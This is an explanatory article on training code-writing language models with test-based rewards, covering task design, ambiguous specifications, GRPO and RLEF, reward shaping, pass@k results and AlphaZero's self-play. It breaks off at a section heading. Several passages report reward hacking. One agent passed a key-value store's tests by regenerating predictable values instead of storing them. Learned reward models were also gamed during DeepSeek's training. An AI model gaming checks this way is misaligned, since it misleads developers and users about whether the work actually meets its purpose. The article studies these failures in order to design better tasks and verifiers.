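# Training code-writing AI on automatically checked rewards, and where human-written specifications come back in

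## What a programming task must contain before a model can be trained on it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. In programming, the model writes a program, a computer runs it against a set of tests, and training makes the model more likely to write programs that pass and less likely to write programs that fail. The method spread in 2024 and 2025, first in mathematics and code, and most openly published reasoning models now depend on it. People don't have to read the individual attempts, but they do have to decide beforehand what a correct program would do, which is the harder part.

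### Models, attempts and scores

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Drawing one token, appending it to the text and repeating produces a complete answer. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole outputs for each prompt, and running the same prompt eight times may give eight different programs. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation.

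Models first learn by imitation. Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, explains that predicting the next token pushes a model towards recreating the patterns of its largely human-written training text. Reinforcement learning starts from a problem instead. The model being trained, called the policy, makes one complete attempt, or rollout, and a grader gives it a numerical score, the reward. Training then updates the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more probable. A rollout can be a single short program, but it is much longer for a coding agent, a model that can open files and run commands. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, describes episodes of tens to hundreds of such actions.

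The usual grader for code is a set of unit tests. A unit test is a small program that runs the code on one input and compares the result with the expected one. For a function that doubles numbers, the test might supply 4 and expect 8. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training problems automatically, gives the standard notation. The policy produces several attempts a₁, …, a_G at a question, and a verifier V assigns each a reward rᵢ = V(aᵢ), which is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails.

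### The four parts of a task

A programming task needs a starting situation, a statement of what is wanted and a way to check the result before a model can be trained on it. Training also needs a supply of new tasks, because each task soon stops being useful.

The starting situation for a small exercise may be only the name of an empty function. For an agent's task, it is a whole software project, frozen at one moment in its history, inside a sandbox where the project's code can run. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, therefore counts the project and the sandbox as separate parts of a task, alongside the instruction and the verifier. A model can come to depend on incidental details of the starting situation. The K2-Horizon developers also trained their model on recorded attempts by another model, all of which had the project in a folder named /workspace.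 Their model learned to look there, and its pass rate fell by 40% when they tested it on projects stored elsewhere.

The task statement is usually text, sometimes with sample inputs and outputs, and some statements specify much more than others. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes 1,700 tasks written by experts. In the 1,000 that ask for a change to an existing project, the statement lists requirements that can be graded separately, including edge cases, exact interfaces, output formats and what must stay unchanged.

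Developers normally hide at least part of the check from the model, because a model that could read the tests might write a program that only returns the expected outputs. *CodeMidas* (2026), a system for building tasks from existing code, keeps the verifier outside the model's working environment until grading. When the task is to change an existing project, the check commonly combines two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the change is made correctly. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the change, and catch changes that break something else.

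Everything a task needs can fit in a folder. Each of Rufus-Air's terminal tasks consists of an instruction file, a file that describes the environment and a test script.

New programming tasks take money and labour to produce, whereas the rules of chess and Go generate new positions for as long as play continues. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI labs and task-building start-ups for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, explain why a model needs harder tasks as it improves. If every attempt at a task fails, or every attempt passes, the training procedure has no difference between attempts to learn from. One interviewee considered dropping a task when its pass rate reached around 70%. Interviewees put the price of most tasks at $200 to $2,000, and Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing per task during training, so a faulty task can waste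 more money in training than it cost to buy. Automatic construction changes these costs but does not guarantee quality. The K2-Horizon pipeline produced roughly 64,000 environments that passed validation, and the developers rated 38,000 of them good enough to train on.

### Computed rewards and learned rewards

In an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", kept that method's training objective but replaced the learned reward model with a function that checks the answer.

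*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that automatically checked rewards take little compute and need no human annotation, and that researchers have widely assumed they are hard to game. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that any learned stand-in for human judgement, such as a learned reward, can match every judgement people have given so far and still diverge from them on new cases. A test suite has a firmer basis because it checks what the program did when it ran, but it covers only the inputs that somebody chose, and compares the results with outputs that somebody, or some earlier program, supplied. People giving preferences can recognise a good answer when they see one, whereas people writing tests have to decide what counts as correct before any answer exists.

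### Removing the duplicates from a list

A beginner might be asked to write a program that will "remove the duplicates from a list". This request doesn't specify the order of the result or which copy of a repeated number to keep. Given [3, 1, 3], a programmer could keep the first 3 and return [3, 1], or keep the last 3 and return [1, 3], and either result would satisfy the request. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses almost the same request and points out a more drastic reading, in which a number that occurs twice is removed entirely.

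| Reading | Result for [3, 1, 3] | Result for [2, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first copy, in the original order | [3, 1] | [2, 1] |
| Keep the last copy, in the original order | [1, 3] | [2, 1] |
| Keep one copy, in ascending order | [1, 3] | [1, 2] |
| Drop every number that occurs more than once | [1] | [2, 1] |

No single column separates all four readings. Keeping the last copy and sorting give the same output on [3, 1, 3], and every reading except sorting gives the same output on [2, 1].

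*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a request as ambiguous for code generation if it has two plausible interpretations, I and I′, whose expected outputs differ for at least one input x (F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x)). Its version of the duplicates task asks for the initial order to be preserved, but the request remains ambiguous because keeping the first copy of each number and dropping every number that appears more than once both preserve that order. A version quoted in *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) asks for ascending order. This removes the question of which copy to keep, because the sorted list is the same whichever copy is kept.

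Yang and colleagues also measured how vague wording affects the programs models write. They requested five programs per task and calculated the share of program pairs that gave different test results. On 164 short tasks, ambiguous wording raised this share from 14.09% to 28.29% for GPT-4 and from 6.83% to 17.45% for DeepSeek-V3. Some of these differences come from ordinary errors, since they also occur with the original wording. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and I expect newer ones to choose the most common reading more consistently.

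 Consistency alone would not show that the user had that reading in mind.

### Passing the check, and checking the right thing

Suppose the duplicates task comes with one test, which requires that [3, 1, 3] give [3, 1]. A computer can check in a fraction of a second whether a program passes, but running more programs won't show whether the test captures the intended behavior. As Lahiri puts it, only the user can say whether a specification is correct. During training there is usually no user to ask, so the task's author has to judge on behalf of an imagined one.

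Krentsel and colleagues distinguish three ways for a check to fall short of what people want. An evaluation gap occurs when the check does not enforce the written requirements, usually because the tests do not cover every case. A requirement gap occurs when the written requirements miss part of the intention. A model gap occurs when the conditions assumed in testing differ from those in real use. In one of their examples, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The agent's program achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test, but it regenerated the benchmark's predictable values when needed instead of storing them. The written requirements did not say that the program must store the values, which was a requirement gap. The tests used predictable values although real ones are arbitrary, which was a model gap.

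The errors of a check come in two kinds. A false accept is a wrong program that the check passes, and a false reject is a correct program that the check fails. Gupta and Joshi define their rates as conditional probabilities:

- false accept rate = P(check passes | program is wrong)
- false reject rate = P(check fails | program is correct)

Both definitions assume a standard of correctness separate from the check, and Gupta and Joshi use the reward that the designer intends as that standard. In the duplicates task, suppose the designer wants to keep the last copy of each item but tests only that [3, 1, 3] gives [1, 3]. A program that removes duplicates and sorts the result also passes, which is a false accept. Suppose instead that any order is acceptable, but the designer copied the expected output [3, 1] from one particular solution. A program that returns [1, 3] fails, which is a false reject.

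OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a test that would reject reasonable solutions, taken from a benchmark built on problem reports in public software projects. A user of the scikit-learn library had reported that an option named "copy" had no effect. The hidden test required a warning that the option was obsolete, in the exact wording the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see, so a model that made the option work would have failed.

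Cases like this show that passing unit tests is necessary for correctness only if the tests demand nothing beyond the task. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) relies on this condition when, as is common, it treats passing the public tests as necessary but not sufficient. Developers try to meet the condition by matching task statements to tests. *GLM-5* (2026), which presents another language model, describes adding requirements to the statements so that a solution will be consistent with the tests. This makes the task fair to the model, but it also lets the tests define the task, including any requirements nobody wanted.

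### Wei's argument about verifiable tasks

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argued that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The starting point is an asymmetry. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. Wei names five conditions that make a task suitable for training:

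1. Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The verdict follows the quality of the solution closely.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions by how good they are.

Unit tests are fast and easy to run in parallel. They usually give only a pass or a fail, but Wei notes that averaging these results over many examples gives a graded score.

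Fast, reliable verdicts plausibly help training because they allow many steps, each with a clear signal. The evidence for this from benchmarks is weaker than it looks. Wei observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them, but also that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. There are therefore few hard-to-verify benchmark tasks for comparison.

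Wei's argument mainly concerns whether a program passes the check, and how much computation it takes to find out. It assumes that the check expresses what was wanted, because one of its conditions is that everyone agrees what a good solution is. Wei does recognise that people can make a task easier to verify by working on it in advance, for example by providing test cases with ample coverage. For the duplicates task, that work includes choosing a row of the table.

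Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that hand-written software automates what people can specify, while trained neural networks automate what people can verify, provided that the model can start the task afresh, attempt it many times, and receive an automatic reward for each attempt. This distinction is less sharp when the task is writing software, because someone must first specify how a program should behave before it can be rewarded automatically.

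Keles, a blogger whose writing Wei recommends, adds that the facts a machine checks depend on who chose them, and that two people would be unlikely to write exactly the same tests for the same system. The two programmers with the list [3, 1, 3] would each write a test that the other's program fails.

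## Training a model on the results of running its code

Training on test results means sampling programs, running them, scoring them and updating the model, thousands of times over. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on two reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step.

### One training step

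The system first samples programs from the model, usually at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The programs have to differ from one another because the method learns by comparing them.

Next, the system runs each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with fixed limits, because code written by a model may loop forever or fill the computer's memory. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a problem's own limits where it had any, and otherwise allowed 1 GB of memory and 10 seconds per test. A program that exceeds a limit fails the test, even if it would eventually have reached the right answer.

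The test results then determine the reward. In the simplest scheme, a program gets 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Suppose the task is to remove duplicates from a list, and the hidden test requires [3, 1, 3] to give [3, 1]. Two of eight programs keep the first copy of each number, so they pass and get 1. The other six sort the result or keep the last copy, so they fail and get 0.

The remaining work is to turn these eight numbers into a change in the model's parameters, written θ. The aim is to raise the average reward over tasks x and programs y:

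J(θ) = E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from π_θ(· | x)

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model writes program y when given task x. Nobody can differentiate a test suite, which only runs code and returns a verdict. The policy gradient gets round this with an identity from calculus, ∇π = π ∇log π, which gives

∇J(θ) = E[r(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y | x)]

The term ∇log π_θ(y | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make program y more likely. The formula weights each direction by the program's reward and averages over the sample. The calculation therefore uses the probability the model gave each program and the program's score, but no information about why it passed or failed.

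Gradient estimates from a handful of programs are noisy. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward reduces the noise, and doesn't change the average gradient as long as b doesn't depend on the program being scored. This is because the probabilities of all programs always sum to 1, so the average of ∇log π is zero. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

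### PPO, GRPO and the numbers for eight programs

The main methods differ in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017, trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward. For language models this network is typically about as large as the model itself, so it takes a lot of memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and uses the average reward of the other attempts at the same task, together with the attempt itself. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

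Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

With two passes out of eight, the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433 if we compute it by dividing by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Each passing program gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing program gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the model more likely to keep the first copy of each number and less likely to sort the list, although the request allowed both.

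| Programs that pass, out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if passing | Advantage if failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none pass | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none fail |

Training pushes the model strongly towards a rare success and strongly away from a rare failure. Part of this effect comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which enlarges the advantages on questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Some researchers regard this as an unwanted bias. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) omits the division, which would give advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 in the example.

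GRPO gives every token of a program the same advantage. If a failing program has thirty correct lines and one line with a wrong comparison, the update makes all thirty-one less likely. The correct lines become more likely again only because they also appear in programs that pass, so training needs many samples to distinguish the lines that cause failure from the rest.

The complete objective adds two safeguards against changing the model too fast:

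J_GRPO(θ) = E[(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ)] − β · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in program i, and ρᵢₜ is the current probability of its token t divided by the probability at the time of sampling. The ratio starts at 1 and changes because the system usually makes several updates from one batch of programs. DeepSeek, for example, generated 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 portions for successive updates. If ε = 0.2 and a token in a passing program had a probability of 0.10 when sampled, the formula stops pushing that probability up once it reaches 0.12. In a failing program, it stops pushing the probability down at 0.08.

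The last term of the objective penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. DeepSeek used a weak penalty of β = 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations set β to zero.

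### Why tasks stop being useful

The model learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails or every attempt passes, as the first and last rows of the table show. In both cases, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and only the penalty term can still change the model.

How often this happens depends on the solve rate p, the share of the model's attempts that pass. The probability that G independent attempts all pass or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, this is 92% at a solve rate of 1%, under 1% at a solve rate of 50%, and 66% at a solve rate of 95%. At a solve rate of 1%, doubling the group to 16 attempts only lowers the probability to 85%. The model therefore needs a lot of computation to learn from a very hard task, and it learns nothing from a task it can never solve.

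Each successful update raises the solve rate, so the tasks a model learns most from now will tend to produce uniform groups later. This explains the steady need for harder tasks, which Barber and Denain describe.

Developers often filter exercises by difficulty before training. In *ExecVerify*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter model ten times on each of 393,000 automatically generated exercises and kept the 119,358 that it solved at most three times. The rule has no lower limit, so it also keeps exercises the model never solved. A filter of this kind measures difficulty accurately only for the model used to build it.

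### Early systems

Training models on rewards from running code predates today's reasoning models. CodeRL (2022) combined policy gradients with ordinary next-token training. It also used the model's attempts to train a "critic", which predicted test results, and a repair model, which corrected wrong programs. RLTF (2023) built on CodeRL with a more finely graded reward.

PPOCoder (2023) used PPO with a reward based on both the execution result and similarity to a known solution. Gehring and colleagues observe that the similarity term made training dependent on human-written programs. It also seems poorly suited to the purpose, since a correct program loses reward for taking a different approach. In 2024, Xu and colleagues trained a stronger model, Code Llama 34B, using PPO with only a pass-or-fail reward. Gehring and colleagues describe the resulting gains on difficult competition problems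 as substantial.

### RLEF: learning to use error messages

In all of these systems, the model received test results during training only as a number. A programmer whose code fails a test reads the error message and tries again, but language models in 2024 were surprisingly bad at this. Given a fixed number of attempts, they often did better by starting over each time than by revising a failed program. In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Gehring and colleagues trained models to revise their failed programs.

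Reinforcement learning from execution feedback (RLEF) splits each problem's tests into a public set and a private set. The model writes a program, and the system runs it on the public tests. If a test fails, the system adds a message to the conversation that contains either the input with the expected and actual outputs, the error report, or a note that the program ran out of time or memory. The model then writes a new version. After three attempts, or as soon as a program passes the public tests, the system also runs the final program on the private tests.

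One of the paper's examples asks for the largest remainder a mod b, where both numbers lie between l and r and b is no larger than a. The model's first program printed 13 for the range 8 to 26, where the correct answer is 12. Given this feedback, the model wrote a program that tried every b, which was correct but would have taken about two minutes on the largest public input. After a message about the time limit, it wrote a program that divides r by the first whole number above r/2 and takes the remainder. This program passed both sets of tests.

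Hidden tests are especially necessary here, because the feedback shows the model the expected outputs of the public ones. The private tests use other inputs, and the reward depends on both sets:

- +1 if the final program passes all public and private tests
- −1 if it fails any of them
- −0.2 for any response that contains no valid code

The reward also includes a penalty, with β = 0.05, for moving away from the starting model. Gehring and colleagues added the −0.2 penalty after early runs in which the model produced invalid code in its first two responses, where nothing else penalized it directly.

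Training used PPO, with a value function as the baseline. The value function made one prediction for each response, based on the conversation up to that point, and all tokens in the response shared the resulting advantage.

The training problems came from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems with about 12,700 usable entries. The models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Training took about 20 hours, on 288 graphics processors for the smaller model and 2,304 for the larger one. More than half of the processors generated programs, and the rest updated the model.

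Gehring and colleagues tested models on 165 new problems, allowing up to three attempts at each in one conversation. Training raised the share solved from 10.5% to 16.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27.5% to 40.1% for Llama 3.1 70B. (Their text also gives 38.0% for the larger model, without explaining the difference.) The best earlier result was 29%, from AlphaCodium, a system that used GPT-4 and could draw 100 samples and submit five of them. The 70B model also improved on the HumanEval+ benchmark, which has easier problems and differently formatted feedback, from 75.0% to 80.4%.

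To find the source of the gain, they trained variants of the 8B model with one part of the method changed:

| Training of the 8B model | Validation problems solved (%) | Test problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 10.5 |
| Imitating successful conversations | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, one attempt per problem | 10.2 | 10.9 |
| One attempt per problem, plus a separate repair model | 14.8 | 12.6 |
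| Three attempts, but no feedback between them | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| RLEF with a value prediction for every token | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| RLEF | 17.2 | 16.0 |

The imitation variant learned from more than 300,000 successful conversations of the 70B model but did no better on the test problems than the untrained model. The variants without feedback also show hardly any gain on the test set, since a difference of half a point is less than one problem out of 165. Single-attempt training did help the 70B model, raising its score to 32.9% when it was then given three attempts, but this was still well below 40.1%.

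To test whether the trained models used the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with error messages from an unrelated problem, and the models repaired far fewer programs. But using the feedback explained only part of the improvement. Before training, the models often resubmitted the same program despite the error message. After training, they made larger changes between attempts, which helps somewhat even when the message is useless. The trained models also wrote fewer wrong programs on the first attempt, but more that ran out of time.

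RLEF requires more from the task's author than a single-attempt method does. The author must provide public tests that the model can see and private tests that are hidden from it. The two sets must agree enough that fixing a failure on the public tests makes the code more likely to pass the private ones.

### DeepSeek-R1 and what followed

DeepSeek's reward for code was simpler. The company used a compiler and test cases to check whether the program was correct, and gave equal weight to a second reward for putting the reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero received no human examples of reasoning before this training. It learned to write longer and longer chains of reasoning before its answers, because attempts with longer reasoning were more often right.

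DeepSeek chose not to use a learned reward model for mathematics, code and logic. In large training runs, it had seen such models lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds answers that score well without being good. The company did use learned rewards for general questions when training the later DeepSeek-R1, but only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage, because using them for longer could lead to the same problem.

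The tests used to check code depended on human work. For the code problems among DeepSeek-R1's first training examples, DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from the competition site Codeforces and 2,504 from another, AtCoder. The original test cases are not public, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes how an older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test inputs. The developers then used correct submissions to remove invalid tests and incorrect submissions to select tests that catch real mistakes. This procedure works because competitors had already submitted solutions and a judging system had marked them right or wrong.

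Later projects mostly kept the test-based reward and GRPO, and adjusted the details. *ReCode* (2025) is typical. Its developers removed the penalty for diverging from the reference model and set the clipping range to 0.2 downwards and 0.28 upwards, so that the probability of tokens in successful programs could rise further before clipping stopped the increase. Such adjustments may matter less than the attention they get suggests, and the choice of reward has had larger effects. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, on the same mathematics problems and found only slight differences.

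### What to reward

A reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise matches the goal but wastes information. A program that passes 19 of 20 tests gets the same reward as one that doesn't compile, and hard tasks produce many groups in which every reward is 0. The natural remedy is to reward the fraction of tests passed, as Tang and colleagues did when they trained their model to write code.

Wang and colleagues found that using the fraction as the reward left far fewer groups uniform, so the model received a signal more often. Yet on Codeforces problems, their 8-billion-parameter model performed worse than it did with the all-or-nothing reward. They attribute this to most tests in a typical suite being easy. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a collection of programming problems, more than 90% of the tests had pass rates above 80% on the untrained model's programs.

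For example, suppose 90% of the programs pass each of a problem's nine easy tests and 10% pass its one hard test. The average reward is (9 × 0.9 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.82. A program that passes the nine easy tests and fails the hard one scores 0.9, so its advantage is +0.08. Another program passes the hard test but fails two easy ones, so it scores 0.8 and its advantage is −0.02. The update discourages this second program, even though it is the only one of the two that solves the hard part of the problem.

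Wang and colleagues' method, VeRPO, gives each test its own weight:

w_j = exp(−α p_j) / (N(p_j) + δ)

Here p_j is the share of the current programs that pass test j, and N(p_j) estimates how many tests have a similar pass rate. The numerator gives hard tests more weight, and the denominator keeps many similar tests from outweighing a single unusual one. The constant δ only prevents division by very small numbers. With the denominator alone, each easy test in the example has a weight of about 1/9 and the hard test has a weight of 1. The average reward is now 1.0. The program with the nine easy passes scores 1.0, so it has no advantage, while the program that passed the hard test scores 1.78, an advantage of +0.78.

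VeRPO adds this partial credit to an all-or-nothing reward, so that partial success is never the only goal. The largest reported gain is 8.83 percentage points in programs correct at the first attempt, and the method adds less than 0.02% to the time. The weighting relies on hard tests being valid, because a faulty test that few programs pass also gets a large weight.

ExecVerify rewards the model for understanding what code does while it runs. Tang and colleagues had a language model write short Python programs, ran them, and recorded every step. From these records they generated questions such as which line runs next, or what value a variable has after a given line. The reward in this first stage was

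R = 2 · ((1 − α) · R_output + α · R_steps)

where R_output is 1 if the model predicts the program's final output correctly, R_steps is the share of up to ten step questions it answers correctly, and α = 0.5. A model that gets the output right and six of ten step questions right earns 2 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.6.

Nobody has to specify what these programs are for. Running a program in the Python interpreter gives the correct answer to a question about what it does, so there is no limit to the number of questions that can be generated. Human-written specifications are needed again in the second stage, in which the model writes programs itself and training requires unit tests from human competition problems.

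The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.0 on code generation benchmarks before training, 53.9 after training with unit tests alone, and 57.1 when the execution stage came before the unit-test training. Some of the difference between the last two scores comes from extra training. A version with the same preparatory examples, but rewarded only for predicting inputs and outputs in the first stage, reached 54.9, so the step questions account for about two points. On benchmarks that test whether a model can predict what a program will do, the whole first stage raised the score from 60.8 to 80.8, slightly above a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family.

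Tests can also pass a program that is too slow to use. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, reward speed, which is awkward because a saving of one second means something different for every task. They therefore give each task a simple baseline program with running time T_b and an expert's program with running time T_r. A correct program with running time T_c earns the share of the gap that it closes:

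(T_b − T_c) / (T_b − T_r), limited to the range from 0 to 1

If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's program takes 2 seconds, a program that takes 4 seconds scores 0.75. Beating the baseline adds 0.16, and matching the expert adds another 0.10. Every correct program gets at least 0.15.

Incorrect programs get a small reward based on how far they get: −0.05 if there is no usable code, 0 if it doesn't compile, 0.05 if it crashes and 0.10 if it runs but gives a wrong answer. GRPO enlarges these small differences when it divides by the standard deviation. If seven programs don't compile and the eighth compiles and then crashes, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only one to pass. The model can therefore learn from groups in which every program fails.

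Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 1,413 tasks. On 306 new tasks, the share of correct programs rose from 11.1% to 54.6%, and the average share of the speed gap closed rose from 8.1% to 38.6%, counting incorrect programs as zero. Dividing the second share by the first gives the average for correct programs alone, which was about 73% before training and 71% after. Most of the gain in efficiency therefore came from writing more programs that work, though the model may still have learned something about speed, since it may well have been solving harder tasks after training. The method also requires more human work than a test suite, because an expert has to write a fast solution to every training task. Jing and colleagues tried using GPT-5.4's programs as the reference instead and found them useful but less reliable.

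### Does training add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Most of these results are pass@1 scores, which measure how often a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. For a task with solve rate p and independent attempts, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. For example, a model might solve one task 30% of the time and another 1% of the time before training, then 90% and 0% of the time afterward. Its average pass@1 would rise from 15.5% to 45%. Its average pass@256 would fall from 96% to 50%, because the original model had about a 92% chance of solving the second task at least once in 256 attempts, and the trained model never solves it.

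Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the original models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. In one mathematics run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. For code, they tested two openly available models, CodeR1-Zero with 7 billion parameters and DeepCoder with 14 billion, and reported the same trend. The original models could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models could.

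Code is a good place to test whether reinforcement learning gives a model new solutions, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guesswork. In mathematics, a model with many attempts may hit the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training only makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably. *DeepSeekMath* had reported a similar result for mathematics in 2024. Reinforcement learning made the majority answer across many attempts more accurate, but it did not improve the chance that at least one attempt was right.

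RLEF provides evidence on the other side. When the models could generate 100 responses and submit ten, RLEF raised the 8B model's share of solved test problems from 24.8% to 28.7% and the 70B model's from 50.3% to 54.5%. The gains were smaller than with fewer responses. For the 70B model, the relative improvement fell from 46% with three responses to 8% with 100. Gehring and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied.

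The two findings are less contradictory than they appear. Ten submissions out of 100 responses differs from pass@100 because the score also improves when a larger share of the responses is correct. The RLEF models could also react to error messages, whereas Yue and colleagues tested models that wrote each program in a single turn. Yue and colleagues suggest that interaction over several turns might overcome the limit they found, and they leave open whether much longer training would. Their code models had 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the smaller one was trained for only 832 steps. Results at this scale are weak evidence about the far larger training runs behind current frontier models.

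Pass@1 matters most to someone who asks for one program and uses it. Pass@k at large k matters when a reliable check is available, because a computer can then generate hundreds of programs and keep one that passes. It also matters for training, because GRPO can only reinforce programs that the model writes. Once the solve rate on a task has fallen to zero, that task produces no further signal, and any recovery has to come from what the model learns on other tasks.

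## Why games with fixed rules never run out of training tasks

A chess program can get a steady supply of tasks at the right difficulty by playing against itself, so nobody has to write them. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without seeing any human games.

### How AlphaZero learns

Chess programs have long combined a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, with an evaluation function, which scores the positions reached. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. For decades, experts refined the evaluation functions of the strongest programs by hand. AlphaZero has the same two parts but learns its evaluation function from play.

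Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, use a neural network with parameters θ that takes a board position s and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p gives a probability for each possible move, and v is a number that predicts the result of the game. The parameters start out random, so the first games are played badly.

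Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows one line of play, and it prefers moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have rarely tried. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, give the exact rule for MuZero, a later system from the same family. At each position, the simulation picks the move a with the largest value of

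Q(s, a) + k · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions reached through move a, and P(s, a) is the network's probability for that move. N(s) is the number of simulations that have chosen a move at position s, N(s, a) is the number that chose move a, and k grows slowly with N(s). The second term shrinks each time a simulation tries the move, so the search eventually tries other moves.

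The share of simulations that chose each move gives a new list of probabilities, π. π is usually better than p because it accounts for the consequences of each move. The program draws a move from π, then repeats the process for each side in turn until the game ends. It then applies the rules to get the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

Every position from the game can now serve as a training example, with π and z as the targets. Training minimises

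l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. The third keeps the parameters small.

Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the search runs 200, 560 and 40 of its 800 simulations on them, so π is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The second term is then 1.10, and it would fall to 0.75 if the network matched π exactly. If the network predicted v = 0.1 and the player wins, the first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The update makes the second move more probable and raises the predicted result. The next search starts from better estimates, so it can produce better targets.

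This feedback is much more detailed than GRPO's single score for a whole program, because the search provides separate targets for each position.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion training positions. They used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games and only 64 to train the networks. Each network then played 100 games against a leading program, with one minute per move:

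| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games in training | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero, trained for 3 days |
| Wins | 28 | 90 | 60 |
| Draws | 72 | 2 | 0 |
| Losses | 0 | 8 | 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs, and AlphaGo Zero was AlphaZero's predecessor. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

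### What the rules supply

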